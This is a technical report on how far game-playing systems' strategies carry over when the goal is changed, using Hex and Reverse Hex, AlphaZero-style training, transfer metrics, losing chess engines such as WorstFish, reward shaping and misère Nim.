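# How much of a learned game strategy is independent of the goal being pursued

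## Background: the parts of a game-playing system and where the goal enters

A program that learns to win a game learns how the game works, including which moves are legal and what each move does. It also learns what counts as winning. These two kinds of knowledge are hard to tell apart just by watching the program play, because a good move depends on both. One way to separate them is to change the goal and keep everything else the same. Any skill that still works after the change did not depend on the goal.

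People can easily change goals in a game they already know. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player steers a figure across drifting ice floes. Each landing on a white floe adds a piece to an igloo and turns the floe blue, and the player has to reach the finished igloo before time runs out. Someone who has played for a few minutes can immediately take up a new goal. The paper lists eleven, including getting the lowest possible score, dying as quickly as possible, touching every floe exactly once, and beating a friend by too little to embarrass them. The player can pursue any of these without relearning how the floes drift.

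Their contrast case was the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned Frostbite and 48 other Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. A DQN estimates the total score still to come after each possible action, and the program picks the action with the highest estimate. Lake and colleagues expected a change of goal to have "devastating consequences" for such a network unless someone retrained it. They argued this from the design and did not test it. The DQN was also a poor Frostbite player, reaching less than a tenth of a professional gamer's score after 924 hours of play. The example therefore leaves open which parts of a strong program could switch to pursuing the lowest score or a narrow win, and which would have to learn again from scratch.

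The question matters beyond games because of the orthogonality thesis, the claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Games are one of the few settings where researchers can measure a skill, change the goal and measure the skill again.

### Dynamics and goal

The rules of a game have two parts. The *dynamics* are the starting position, the legal moves, what each move does and when play stops. The *goal* assigns a payoff to each way the game can end, or to events along the way, as in Frostbite, where each floe earns points.

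Many published variants of a game change the dynamics and keep the goal. The Frostbite variants in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) rearrange the floes, remove the birds or add enemies, and one changes only what the player sees, by recolouring part of the display. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) studied nine small changes to the rules of chess. Eight of them change which moves are legal, for example by forbidding castling or letting pawns step sideways. The ninth keeps the same legal moves and changes only the goal, by counting stalemate as a win for the player who forces it instead of a draw.

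The board game Hex has a variant that reverses the goal. In ordinary Hex, two players, Black and White, take turns placing one stone of their colour on any empty cell of a diamond-shaped board made of hexagons. Stones never move or leave the board. Each player owns two opposite sides, and whoever joins them with an unbroken chain of stones wins. Draws cannot happen because a full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player.

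In Reverse Hex, also known as Rex or misère Hex, the player who connects their own two sides loses. *The Combinatorial Game Theory of Reverse Hex* (Hockaday, 2025) uses the same diagram as an example of a finished game of Hex and of Rex. White's stones form a chain between White's two sides, so White has won if the game is Hex and lost if it is Rex. For convenience, Hockaday lets play continue until the board is full, while real players stop at the first complete chain because the result can no longer change. Either convention works for both games. The two games therefore differ only in the sign of the payoff. If z is a player's payoff for a finished game of Hex, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the payoff for the same game of Rex is −z.

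On a tiny board, this minus sign would be no obstacle. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes the textbook way to solve a game of this type. The solver builds the tree of all positions that can arise, scores the finished games at its tips, then works backwards, giving each earlier position the value of the best move available to the player whose turn it is. The dynamics alone determine the shape of the tree, and the goal enters only through the scores at the tips. Someone with the complete tree for Hex could reverse those scores and repeat the calculation to get a perfect Rex player. The values and best moves might change anywhere in the tree, but the calculation would need no new facts about the game.

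Nobody can write out that tree for a board of ordinary size, since 11×11 Hex has roughly 10^56 positions. Practical programs instead rely on two kinds of estimate. A *policy* maps positions to moves, or to probabilities of moves. A *value function* gives the payoff a player can expect from a position. That payoff depends on the dynamics, the goal, and how both players will play from there, so every value function assumes some policy.

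Because of that last dependence, negating an accurate value function for Hex does not produce an accurate one for Rex. The negated function gives the payoff a Rex player could expect if both sides kept playing good Hex, each trying to build the chain that loses at Rex. A Rex player needs to know the expected payoff when both sides try to avoid building that chain.

### Inside an AlphaZero-type system

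*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go given only the rules. Earlier the same year, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) described a system built on the same principles for Hex on a 9×9 board, so Hex can serve as the example throughout.

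The program gives the network the board position as a stack of grids, one marking the cells with the player's own stones, another marking the opponent's, and so on. This input describes the state of play but not the goal, which the network does not need as an input because it never changes during training. The input is not fully separate from the goal in every game. AlphaZero's chess input, for example, includes counters for repeated positions and for moves without progress, because those events lead to automatic draws.

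For a position s, the network computes a list of move probabilities **p**, called a policy, and a single number v between −1 and +1, called a value function. Both depend on the goal, because v predicts the payoff and **p** gives higher probability to moves that tend to lead to a high payoff. The two outputs share most of the network's layers, so training for the goal also shapes the features that those layers compute. The design doesn't determine whether the same features would be useful for another goal.

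**Search improves on the first guess.** *Search* means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing. An AlphaZero-type system uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a growing tree of continuations in many short simulations; AlphaZero ran 800 of them for each move in training. At every step down the tree, the simulation follows the move with the highest score on a formula. In the Hex system of Anthony and colleagues the formula was

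r(s,a)/n(s,a) + c·√(log n(s)/n(s,a)) + w·p(a|s)/(n(s,a)+1)

Here n(s) is the number of visits to position s, n(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried move a there, r(s,a) is the total of the results of those tries, p(a|s) is the network's probability for the move, and c and w are constants. The goal enters through the average result r/n and the network's probability. The square-root term is a bonus for moves the search has neglected, and it depends only on visit counts, so its formula is the same for any goal.

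The search also needs the rules, which Silver and colleagues supplied in full. The program uses them to work out which position follows from each move and to score any simulation that reaches the end of a game. Working out positions involves only the game's dynamics, while the scoring rule explicitly defines the goal. Most simulations stop long before the end, and for those AlphaZero uses the network's v in place of the result.

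**Self-play supplies the lessons.** In *self-play* a system learns from games against itself or its earlier versions. AlphaZero chose moves for both sides by search, recorded the share of visits that each move received (written **π**), and scored the finished game as z, with 0 for a draw. Training then adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where this c is a different constant from the one above. The squared term pulls the forecast v towards the actual result, so the goal acts on it directly. The middle term pulls **p** towards the moves that the search preferred, and the goal reaches it second-hand, by way of everything that steered the search. The last term only keeps the parameters small. With the adjusted network the system plays more games, and the cycle repeats; for chess it ran through 44 million games in nine hours.

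**The goal also affects which positions the network trains on**, although no formula shows this. The network trains only on positions that arise when both sides pursue the goal, apart from some random noise that Silver and colleagues added to widen the choice of moves. Two good Hex players race to build chains and stop when one succeeds, usually with much of the board empty. *A Reverse Hex Solver* (Young and Hayward, 2017) reports an earlier mathematical result that either player can avoid losing at Rex until the board is full. A network trained on Hex would therefore have seen few of the crowded boards on which good Rex players decide their games, and its estimates there could be poor even for quantities unrelated to who wins.

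### What a one-line change would do

Suppose a programmer takes a finished Hex system and edits only the line that scores a completed game. The board encoding, the move rules and the bonus for neglected moves work as before. Simulations that reach the end of the game now return the correct Rex result, but those that stop early still return a Hex forecast, and **p** still directs the search towards moves that build chains. Close to the end of a game, most simulations run to the finish, so the edit would affect how the program plays. In the opening almost none do, so the program would keep playing something close to Hex.

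An older form of tree search would switch completely to the new goal. It has no network and estimates a position by playing random moves from there to the end of the game, so every simulation uses the edited line. But it plays much worse than a search with a network. When Anthony and colleagues gave both types 10,000 simulations per move at Hex, the search with a policy network won 97% of the games. Doubling the plain search's simulations let it beat the original plain search in only 56% of games. Adding the network therefore helped far more than doubling the simulations, but the network is also the part that was trained for the old goal.

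Search also adds a great deal of playing strength. Plaat puts the gap between AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor at Go, and its network playing without search at around 2,000 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, which means the full program would almost certainly win a game between them. The search relied on the network's forecasts, so the gap measures what the two achieve together and cannot be credited to a goal-free half of the system.

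Programs that do no learning can also be divided into parts that depend on the goal and parts that don't. Young and Hayward built their Rex solver from an existing Hex solver. They kept the overall search method and removed the shortcuts that hold only for Hex, such as a rule for discarding certain cells as permanently inferior. They replaced the routines that detect guaranteed connections with routines that detect when a player can force the opponent to connect. Without the procedure that finds these forced connections, the solver took about ninety times as long on a set of 5×5 test positions. It still reached correct answers, so the goal-specific knowledge made the search faster, and on larger boards that speed determines whether the program finishes at all.

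Builders of AlphaZero-type systems have mostly avoided the problem of adapting a network to a new goal by training a new one from scratch. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of their three games. Plaat remarks that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well, but the two games differ in nearly every way, so this is weak evidence about the effect of changing only the goal. Tomašev and colleagues trained a new network for each of their chess variants, including the one that changes only the payoff for stalemate. They wanted to compare the variants and did not test whether the ordinary chess network could adapt.

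In general game playing, by contrast, programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game, including its goal, as a formal description and have to play without a human expert preparing them for it. Ludii, the system that Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) used in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, holds more than 500 games written in one such description language. These programs receive a new goal as a different line in the description. According to Anthony and colleagues, the leading programs in the field's main competition relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no long training beforehand. Plaat writes that programs of this kind usually trade playing strength for generality.

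## What "independent of the goal" can mean, and how to measure it

"Independent of the goal" can mean at least four things, so it would be premature to call a general game-playing program's skill independent and an AlphaZero-type system's skill dependent.

Two goals have *shared moves* when the moves that are good under one are also good under the other. This is a property of the game and doesn't depend on who is playing. Counting stalemate as a win in chess probably leaves the best move unchanged in most positions, because most positions are far from stalemate.

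A *shared representation* encodes features of a position that are useful under both goals. Whether completing a chain wins or loses the game, a Hex player needs to know which stones connect.

*Shared procedure.* The same search or learning algorithm finds good play under both goals.

*Easy switching.* In this sense, a strategy is independent of the goal if a small change to the finished system makes it pursue the other goal. The size of the change has to be measured in a stated unit, such as lines of code, computing time or training games. For the complete Hex tree, switching to Rex takes few lines of code but a huge amount of computing time.

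A player can have any of these without the others. Someone who has memorised moves that happen to suit both goals will play well after the goal changes, despite having no procedure for finding further moves. Hex and Rex players both need to see connections, but often want opposite moves. AlphaZero used the same training procedure for three games, but transferred no learned knowledge between them. Switching goals can also take little work and still produce poor play. ecrucru's *Worse Chess* offers a short script that sits between a chess engine and the screen and passes on the move that the engine ranks last. The script reverses the engine's preferences without retraining anything, but doesn't make the engine good at losing, as the last part of this section explains.

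### Four measures

Each sense calls for a different experiment, depending on what the experimenter keeps from the old player.

| Sense | What the experimenter keeps | What to measure under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared moves | The finished player, unchanged | Zero-shot transfer: its score with no further training |
| Cheap switching | The finished player, with one specified edit | Jumpstart: its first score, minus that of an untrained player |
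| Shared representation | The inner layers, with fresh output layers | Training time needed to reach a threshold score |
| Shared procedure | The search or learning algorithm | Final strength after training |

In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) treat zero-shot transfer and jumpstart as a single measure, since both concern performance before the system has any data from the new task. Separating them is useful here because a player with no information about the new goal can succeed only if its old moves still work, whereas a player given an edited scoring rule or a formal description of the new game can use that information to adapt. In *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2023) argue that such descriptions contain information that could make effective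 zero-shot transfer possible.

A test of representation has to deal with the output layers, which hold the old preferences among moves. In *Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Agents in General Game Playing*, McEwan and Thielscher either copied the layer that produces move probabilities and let it retrain, or gave it random starting values and copied the rest. They expected copying that layer to help when good moves stay good, and resetting it to help otherwise. If a network with a reset move layer still learns faster than one trained from scratch, its other layers contain something useful for the new goal. This may not be purely knowledge of the dynamics, since those layers also learned under the old goal.

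Measuring transfer by final strength requires a comparison with a network trained from scratch on the new goal. If that network becomes strong and the transferred one does not, the learning algorithm suits both goals but the old network is a poor starting point. This is called *negative transfer*, and it can also appear earlier in training as slower progress.

Taylor and Stone (2009) warn in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* that none of the usual measures is sufficient alone. Jumpstart doesn't measure learning in the new task. Two systems can reach the same final performance after very different amounts of practice, and it is often hard to tell when a system has stopped improving. Time to threshold depends on the threshold researchers choose. McEwan and Thielscher found networks with a strong jumpstart that reached the threshold no sooner than a network trained from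 scratch, so the conclusion drawn from a single experiment can depend on the measure used.

It also matters whether a measure counts the time spent on earlier training. Taylor and Stone distinguish the time spent on the new task from the total time spent on both. Soemers and colleagues trained each network for 20 hours on one game, then for another 20 on a second, and compared it with a network trained for 20 hours on the second game alone. This is a fair test of whether knowledge from the first game helps or hinders learning the second. It could not show that learning both games in turn takes less total time than learning the second alone, because the transferred network had twice the training. Rusu and colleagues gave their networks only 10 million steps to adapt to a new variant of an Atari game, compared with 200 million for a network trained on that variant from the start. Such a short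 limit favors networks that adapt quickly and gives little evidence of how well they would eventually play.

The size of the change needs reporting too. McEwan and Thielscher sort new goals by what happens to the old winning positions, and their variants of Connect-4, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, show the range:

- The old wins still count and there are new ones as well, as when a zigzag of four also wins.
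- An old win is part of a new one, as when a player needs five in a row.
- Some old wins now lose.
- Every old win is a loss, and every old loss a win.

A good zero-shot score would be much more surprising under the inverse goal than on the zigzag version, where it might reflect only shared moves.

### The share of competence retained

To compare results across games, it helps to put the transferred player on a scale between no training and full training under the new goal:

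retained share = (S_transferred − S_untrained) / (S_trained − S_untrained)

Here S is a player's score under the new goal against a fixed opponent. In an invented example, an untrained player wins 10 of 100 games, a player trained on the new goal wins 70, and a player transferred from the old goal wins 40. The retained share is (40 − 10)/(70 − 10) = 0.5. If the transferred player wins only 4 games, the share is (4 − 10)/60 = −0.1, so its old training has left it worse off than no training. The share can also exceed 1, as it would if the transferred player won 76 games, giving a share of 1.1.

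Taylor and Stone discuss a related measure, the transfer ratio, which divides the extra reward collected during training by the reward collected without transfer. In their example, totals of 1,000 with transfer and 500 without give a ratio of 1.0. They point out that a constant bonus changes the ratio. If both learners received an extra 500 points, it would fall to 0.5 even though neither played differently. The retained share avoids this problem because a constant added to all three scores cancels out. Changing the units doesn't affect it either.

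The formula can mislead if either reference player is poorly chosen. In an AlphaZero-type system, even an untrained network is paired with a search that uses the rules and the new goal. The untrained player should therefore have the same search, or the formula will credit the old network with skill that comes from the search. If the fully trained player has had too little training, the share can exceed 1. When Soemers and colleagues moved networks from small boards to large ones, some beat networks trained on the large board. The large-board networks had completed fewer rounds of training in the same 20 hours.

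The choice of opponent can distort the share even more. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points above the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Suppose, as an invented example, that the ratings under the new goal are 0 for the untrained player, 1,000 for the transferred one and 2,000 for the trained one. The transferred player has kept half of the competence when measured in rating points. When measured by scores against an opponent rated 2,000, it has kept less than 1%, because it and the untrained player both lose almost every game. Against an opponent rated 0, it has kept about 99%, because it and the trained player both win almost every game.

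Head-to-head results of 0% or 100% don't measure how far apart two players are. Soemers and colleagues tested zero-shot transfer by playing 300 games between the transferred player and one trained on the target game. A result near 50% shows that the two are about equally strong. But the invented player with half its competence left would win about one game in 300 on average, and would have roughly a two in five chance of winning none, the same result as a player that had kept nothing. Zero wins in 300 shows that the true rate is probably below 1%, which puts the gap at more than about 800 Elo points, with no upper limit. A result of 100% likewise gives only a lower limit on the transferred player's advantage.

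A range of opponents fixes this, provided that some of them are close in strength to each player under test. One way to build such a range is to have a strong program play a random move on a set fraction of its turns. McEwan and Thielscher used a single outside opponent, a tree search without a network, with two seconds per move. After every 50 rounds of training, their players played 50 games against it, with the first two moves chosen at random so that the games would differ. This is better than a match between two very unequal players, but 50 games give only a rough estimate, since a player with an even chance in each game could easily win between 18 and 32 of them.

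### One policy, several goals

So far the experimenter has known which goal the old player was pursuing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who sees only the moves cannot determine the goal without further assumptions, however many moves they see. They were writing about machines that try to learn what people want from what people do, but the proof applies to any player.

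They describe an agent as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, which is a goal in this report's terms, and p is a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer in their argument knows the dynamics completely and knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation could add nothing. At least three readings still fit:

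- a good planner p with goal R
- a perverse planner −p with goal −R, where −p does for any goal what p would do for its opposite
- a fixed habit, meaning a planner that produces π whatever goal it receives, paired with a reward of zero everywhere.

The perverse planner fits because the two minus signs cancel: −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The habit fits by construction with every reward function, so the policy alone can't rule out any goal. Anyone who acts on one of the fitting goals risks at least half of the worst possible loss.

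Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. Any pair that fits already contains enough information to produce π, by running the planner on the reward. The fixed-habit explanation needs only π and a short wrapper, so it is never much longer than the simplest pair that fits. Changing two signs also adds almost nothing to the length. These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short, but ordinary languages meet that condition. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept for a person is considerably longer than the fixed-habit one, because it has to specify which of the person's many choices were mistakes.

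That conjecture seems less convincing for game programs. The shortest description of a trained network's policy may well be its training code plus the scoring rule, which is the reading with a planner and a goal. That reading would still have no real advantage over the habit reading, which could use the same code to compute the policy and then apply that policy regardless of the goal supplied.

**Assumptions about the planner narrow the choice.** One common assumption, *noisy rationality*, is that an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value. This makes better actions more likely, which excludes the perverse planner. But it also makes systematic mistakes look like preferences. If a chess program misjudged the same kind of drawn ending every time, an observer relying on this assumption could conclude that the program preferred draws.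 Armstrong and Mindermann call the necessary assumptions *normative*, because they define what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable mistake and cannot come from observation alone. They infer that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want.

**Experiments on a program can show more than observation can.** The builder of a game program can replace R with a new goal R′ and leave the rest unchanged. If the program is a fixed habit, its moves will stay the same. If it contains a planner that works for many goals, it will play well for R′. Real systems can fall in between, as the Hex program with an edited scoring line would. The retained share measures these mixed cases.

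No edit to the goal can distinguish the good planner p from the perverse planner −p, because −p(−R′) equals p(R′) for every new goal R′. This doesn't affect measurements of transfer, since both readings imply that the same amount of skill survives, and we can define the goal as whatever the planner's choices promote. But the sign matters for a machine that is supposed to help someone, because a machine that gets it wrong would work against what that person wants.

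### A chess program that loses every game

WorstFish is a program on the chess site Lichess that is built to lose. According to its builder's description there, it has Stockfish 14, a very strong chess engine, evaluate every legal move for up to a tenth of a second, then plays the worst one. Visitors are invited to try to lose to it. The program could be described as incompetent at chess or as skilled at losing.

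Games against ordinary opponents cannot measure how well a program plays to lose, because those opponents are trying to win. Both players then work towards the same result, so even a program that moved at random would lose practically every game to a good player. An untrained program and one fully trained to lose would therefore both score 100%, and the formula for the retained share would become zero divided by zero.

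Losing on purpose is difficult when the opponent is also trying to lose. *A Stockfish that tries to lose every game of chess* (Birchfield, 2021) opened a discussion among chess programmers about Badfish, another altered version of Stockfish. One of them, Uri Blass, argued that its author had misunderstood the task. He said the way to lose to such an opponent is to play well at first, win nearly all of their pieces, and then use the extra material to force them to give checkmate. He showed this in a game against a program that moves at random. Blass took everything except the king and two pawns, promoted a pawn to a second queen, gave up some of his own pieces, and on move 65 left the program with only one legal move, a pawn move that checkmated him.

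H. G. Muller agreed. He wrote that for much of the game, a player who wants to lose should value positions much as a player who wants to win does. He added that the same holds in Nim, a game of taking sticks from heaps, where it makes no difference until late in the game whether taking the last stick wins or loses. He called it a common misconception that the opposite goal requires a negated evaluation.

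So the two readings lead to different predictions. A skilled loser facing another loser would look like a strong chess player for most of the game. A program that merely makes bad moves would give its pieces away and soon have none left to force its opponent to win. Another poster in Birchfield's discussion called the altered Stockfish "alright at not winning" but "not good at forcing you to win".

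WorstFish has the same weakness by design. It reverses Stockfish evaluations, which are based on both sides continuing to try to win. Negated Hex values do not suit Rex for the same reason. WorstFish therefore identifies bad moves in a normal game very well, but it does not plan for an opponent that is also trying to lose.

In the Lichess forum thread *Anybody ever lost to worstfish?*, players describe exploiting this. They capture most of WorstFish's pieces, block the position so that the rest have few moves, bring their own king next to WorstFish's, and surround their own king with their own pieces so that any check will be mate. Eventually WorstFish has to give check. Posters treat this as a feat, which suggests that it isn't easy to lose to WorstFish by accident, but the evidence is anecdotal and includes no count of failed attempts. In Birchfield's discussion, a poster named CMCanavessi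 objected that Blass had beaten only a random mover, and that such simple traps would not work against Andworst, an engine with its evaluation inverted. He suggested a match between Andworst and Badfish, but nobody in the discussion reported playing one.

On this evidence, WorstFish is very good at picking the move that a strong engine would rate lowest. That is a different goal from being checkmated, so WorstFish is neither incompetent nor an accomplished loser. The test with a losing opponent can't distinguish an accomplished loser from a perfectly perverse player who wants to win, because under Armstrong and Mindermann's definition the two make the same move in every position.

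A contest in losing also needs rules against trivial ways to lose, such as resigning on the first move, which one of the programmers proposed. Established losing variants tend to change other rules as well as the goal. In GNU's *Losers Chess*, a player wins by being checkmated or by being left with a bare king, but must also capture whenever a capture is possible. Compulsory capture makes it much easier to force an opponent's pieces around the board. A chess program might therefore do badly at Losers Chess because of this rule rather than the new goal.

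## How far the best play itself changes when the goal changes

Uri Blass and H. G. Muller argued that a player who wants to lose at chess should play ordinary good chess for most of the game. Their argument is about best play, so whether it is right doesn't depend on any chess program. It also matters for any test of transfer, because the result depends partly on how many good moves the two goals share. Chess is too large to check the argument exactly, but mathematicians have fully solved some smaller games.

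### Changes of goal that leave best play alone

Some changes to the payoffs don't change the best moves. If a win is worth 10 and a loss −10, instead of 1 and −1, the moves still rank in the same order. The same is true if a player gets a fixed bonus at the end of every game, win or lose. This holds even in games with dice, because each change affects the average payoff of every move in the same way.

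In a game without chance, perfect play depends only on how the results are ranked. Some chess tournaments award three points for a win and one for a draw, but a win still ranks above a draw and a draw above a loss, so perfect play would stay the same. Fallible players might take more risks, because an even gamble between winning and losing now averages 1.5 points, compared with 1 for a safe draw. Playing Go for the largest possible margin does change the goal, because larger wins then rank above smaller ones.

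Rewards given during the game need more care. Designers of learning systems often add *shaping* rewards, which are small rewards for progress, because a single result at the end gives a learner little guidance. A poorly chosen shaping reward changes the goal. For example, a chess program that earned a point for every capture might prolong a won game to capture more pieces.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of payment that never changes the best play of a single agent. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended the result to games with several players. The designer first chooses a *potential* Φ, which assigns a number to every position and assigns zero to every position where the game is over. A move from position s to position s′ then earns the extra payment

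F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. For a board game it can be 1.

In chess, Φ could be a player's lead in material. Capturing a piece then earns a payment and losing one costs the same amount. The last move of the game takes back whatever lead remains, because Φ drops to zero. Over a whole game that runs from s₀ to s_T, the payments add up to

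[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The total of the added rewards depends only on the starting position, so the players' moves cannot change it. These rewards may still help a learner find good play sooner.

Lu and colleagues proved that the shaped game has exactly the same *equilibria* as the original, meaning combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. This holds even if each player has a different potential. They also proved that no other form of extra reward for moving from one position to the next preserves the equilibria in every game.

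*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another change to the goal that leaves the best play the same, this one for games with chance. A reward can move from one result of a chance event to another as long as the average stays the same. For example, a payment of 6 for rolling a six can become a payment of 1 for every roll. The two are equivalent only if the die is fair, so whether two goals have the same best play can depend on the game's probabilities.

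### Reversing the goal is more than changing a sign

The reason that negated Hex values do not suit Rex applies to every game of this kind, and it fits in two lines. Suppose the first player makes a move x, the second player replies with y, and u(x, y) is the first player's payoff. With best play by both sides, the first player can expect

V(u) = max_x min_y u(x, y)

because the second player picks the reply that leaves the first player worst off. If every payoff changes sign, the value becomes

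V(−u) = max_x min_y [−u(x, y)] = −min_x max_y u(x, y)

Negating the old value would give −max_x min_y u(x, y). The correct formula also swaps the maximum and the minimum, because both players now want the opposite of what they wanted before. A longer game has more layers of maximum and minimum, and every layer switches.

For example, in a small game, the first player can go left or right. If they go left, the second player chooses whether the first player wins or loses. If they go right, the game ends in a draw whatever the second player does.

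| First move | Possible results | Value under the old goal | Old value negated | True value under the reversed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +1 or −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going left is a mistake under both goals because it lets the opponent choose the result. A player who chose moves by the negated values would still go left, and WorstFish makes the same error.

If left leads to a win for the first player whatever the second player does, it is the best move under the old goal and the worst under the reversed one. So old preferences are least reliable after a reversal when the moves already played have settled the result. While the result is open, a player wants to control it under either goal, as Blass did in his game against the random mover.

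### Nim, counted position by position

Nim is simple enough to show exactly where the best play changes when the goal changes. Two players face several heaps of objects and take turns removing any number of objects from one heap. The moves are the same in both versions of the game, but the player who takes the last object wins in *normal play* and loses in *misère play*.

To play the normal game perfectly, a player writes each heap size in binary and adds up the columns without carrying, so that an even column gives 0 and an odd column gives 1. The result is the *nim-sum*. For heaps of 1, 5, 4 and 2 the calculation is

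001 + 101 + 100 + 010 → 010

which is 2 in ordinary notation. The player to move can win whenever the nim-sum is not zero, by moving to a position where it is zero. Any reply makes it non-zero again, and the player can restore the zero each time until nothing is left. From 1, 5, 4, 2 the only winning move is to remove the heap of 2.

The misère strategy is the same as the normal one until a player is about to leave only heaps of one. That player should leave an even number of heaps in the normal game and an odd number in the misère game.

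The game starts with heaps of 1, 5, 4 and 2 objects, and each heap can shrink to any smaller size, including zero. That gives 2 × 6 × 5 × 3 = 180 positions, counting the start and the empty table. They can be grouped by how many *large* heaps, those with two or more objects, are left.

If there is no large heap, every heap holds 0 or 1 objects, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 positions. Each turn then removes one heap, so the players have no real choices, and whether the number of heaps left is odd or even decides who takes the last object. Reversing the goal therefore changes the winner in all 16 positions.

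With exactly one large heap, that heap can have four sizes if it started as the 5, three if it started as the 4, and one if it started as the 2. The other three heaps are each 0 or 1, which gives (4 + 3 + 1) × 8 = 64 positions. The player to move wins under both goals, either by cutting the large heap to one object or by removing it. One of these moves leaves an even number of ones and the other leaves an odd number, so each goal has a single winning move, which always differs from the other goal's.

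The remaining 100 positions have at least two large heaps. No single move can get rid of them all, so every move leads to a position with the same winner under both goals. The winner and all the winning moves therefore stay the same. In 20 of these positions the nim-sum is zero, and the player to move has no winning move under either goal.

Muller's remark that the goal makes no difference until late in Nim is therefore correct. Suppose the first player removes the 2, leaving 1, 5, 4, and the second player removes the 4. The first player now faces 1 and 5. In the normal game the winning move cuts the 5 to 1, and in the misère game it removes the 5. Every later move is forced. From any start with at least two large heaps, the winning side faces this choice exactly once, because it never leaves a single large heap.

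The count of 100 out of 180 is a poor guide to how well an unchanged player would do. A perfect player of normal Nim who moves first from 1, 5, 4, 2 always takes the last object, whatever the opponent does. Under the misère rule, that player would lose every game, even to an opponent who moved at random. A player who moved at random would do better, so the retained share would be below zero. But changing one decision per game would make the original player perfect again.

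The proportion of unchanged positions also depends on the heaps. With four heaps of seven objects, it rises to 3,888 of 4,096, or 95%, but a player using the normal-play strategy would still get the decisive move wrong.

### Nim is an unusually easy case

In *On tame, pet, domestic, and miserable impartial games* (2015), Gurvich and Ho study *impartial* games, in which both players always have the same moves available. They credit Charles Bouton with noticing in 1901 that normal and misère Nim are very similar, and identify many other games with this property, including subtraction games, in which players may remove only certain numbers of objects from a heap. In *tame* games, the class that includes Nim, switching between normal and misère play can change the winner only at what Gurvich and Ho call *swap positions*. *Vertex Nim played on graphs* (2012) studies a version of Nim with heaps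 at the points of a network. At least for the networks the paper solves, the switch likewise changes the winner only when every heap has size one.

*Restricted developments in partizan misère game theory* (Milley and Renault, 2016) surveys games in which the two players, Left and Right, may have different moves. Each position has one of four outcomes: Left wins, Right wins, whoever moves first wins, or whoever moves second wins. Every combination of a normal-play outcome and a misère-play outcome occurs in some game, so knowing who wins in normal play doesn't, in general, help predict who wins in misère play.

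Preferences between moves don't simply reverse either. Suppose Left has a spare move that Right can't use. In normal play, where a player who cannot move loses, a spare move is always an advantage. In misère play, where a player who cannot move wins, its value depends on the rest of the board. If it is Left's turn and nothing else remains, the spare move makes Left lose, because Left has to use it and Right then cannot move. If there is also one move that either player could take, the spare move lets Left win, because Left uses it and Right has to take the other, leaving Left unable to move.

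Even a strategy that seems to rely only on symmetry can fail when the goal changes. If a position consists of two halves that are identical except that the players' roles are swapped, the second player can copy every move in the other half and so always make the last move. As *An Investigation of Partizan Misere Games* (2010) points out, this strategy wins every normal game, where the last player to move wins, but loses every misère game, where the last player to move loses.

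*Misère Quotients for Impartial Games* (Plambeck and Siegel, 2008) explains why misère play is so much harder to analyse than normal play. In normal play, every position of an impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim heap, so a player can replace each independent part of a position with one number and combine the numbers by the nim-sum. Misère play has no such general simplification. Positions in impartial games that last at most six moves fall into only seven kinds under normal play, but more than 2^4171779 under misère play.

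Dawson's Chess shows the practical effect of changing the goal. T. R. Dawson invented the game in 1935. Two rows of pawns face each other, captures are compulsory, and whoever moves last loses. Richard Guy solved the version in which the last mover wins, partly because he had forgotten Dawson's actual rule. The original was still unsolved when Plambeck and Siegel wrote about it more than 70 years later.

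They did solve several other misère games by treating two positions as equivalent if they were interchangeable within the game at hand, even if not in every possible game. For a game called Guiles, this reduced all positions to 42 classes, which their program found in under a second.

The goal determines which differences between positions a player can ignore. A player in normal play can treat two positions as the same when a player in misère play has to tell them apart, although the legal moves are the same in both games. This affects whether the two goals can share a representation, as well as whether they share moves, because a compact description that is sufficient for one goal may leave out something needed for the other. Plambeck and Siegel measured how hard it is to find a general rule, not how often perfect players with different goals would choose different moves, so their work doesn't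 show that the best moves usually differ.

Reversing the goal can also change whether anyone wins. In *Galton-Watson games*, Holroyd and Martin (2019) studied games on randomly generated trees, where play can go on forever and then counts as a draw. They proved that, on the same kind of tree, a draw is at least as likely in misère play as in normal play.

### The winner of Hex can depend on the size of the board

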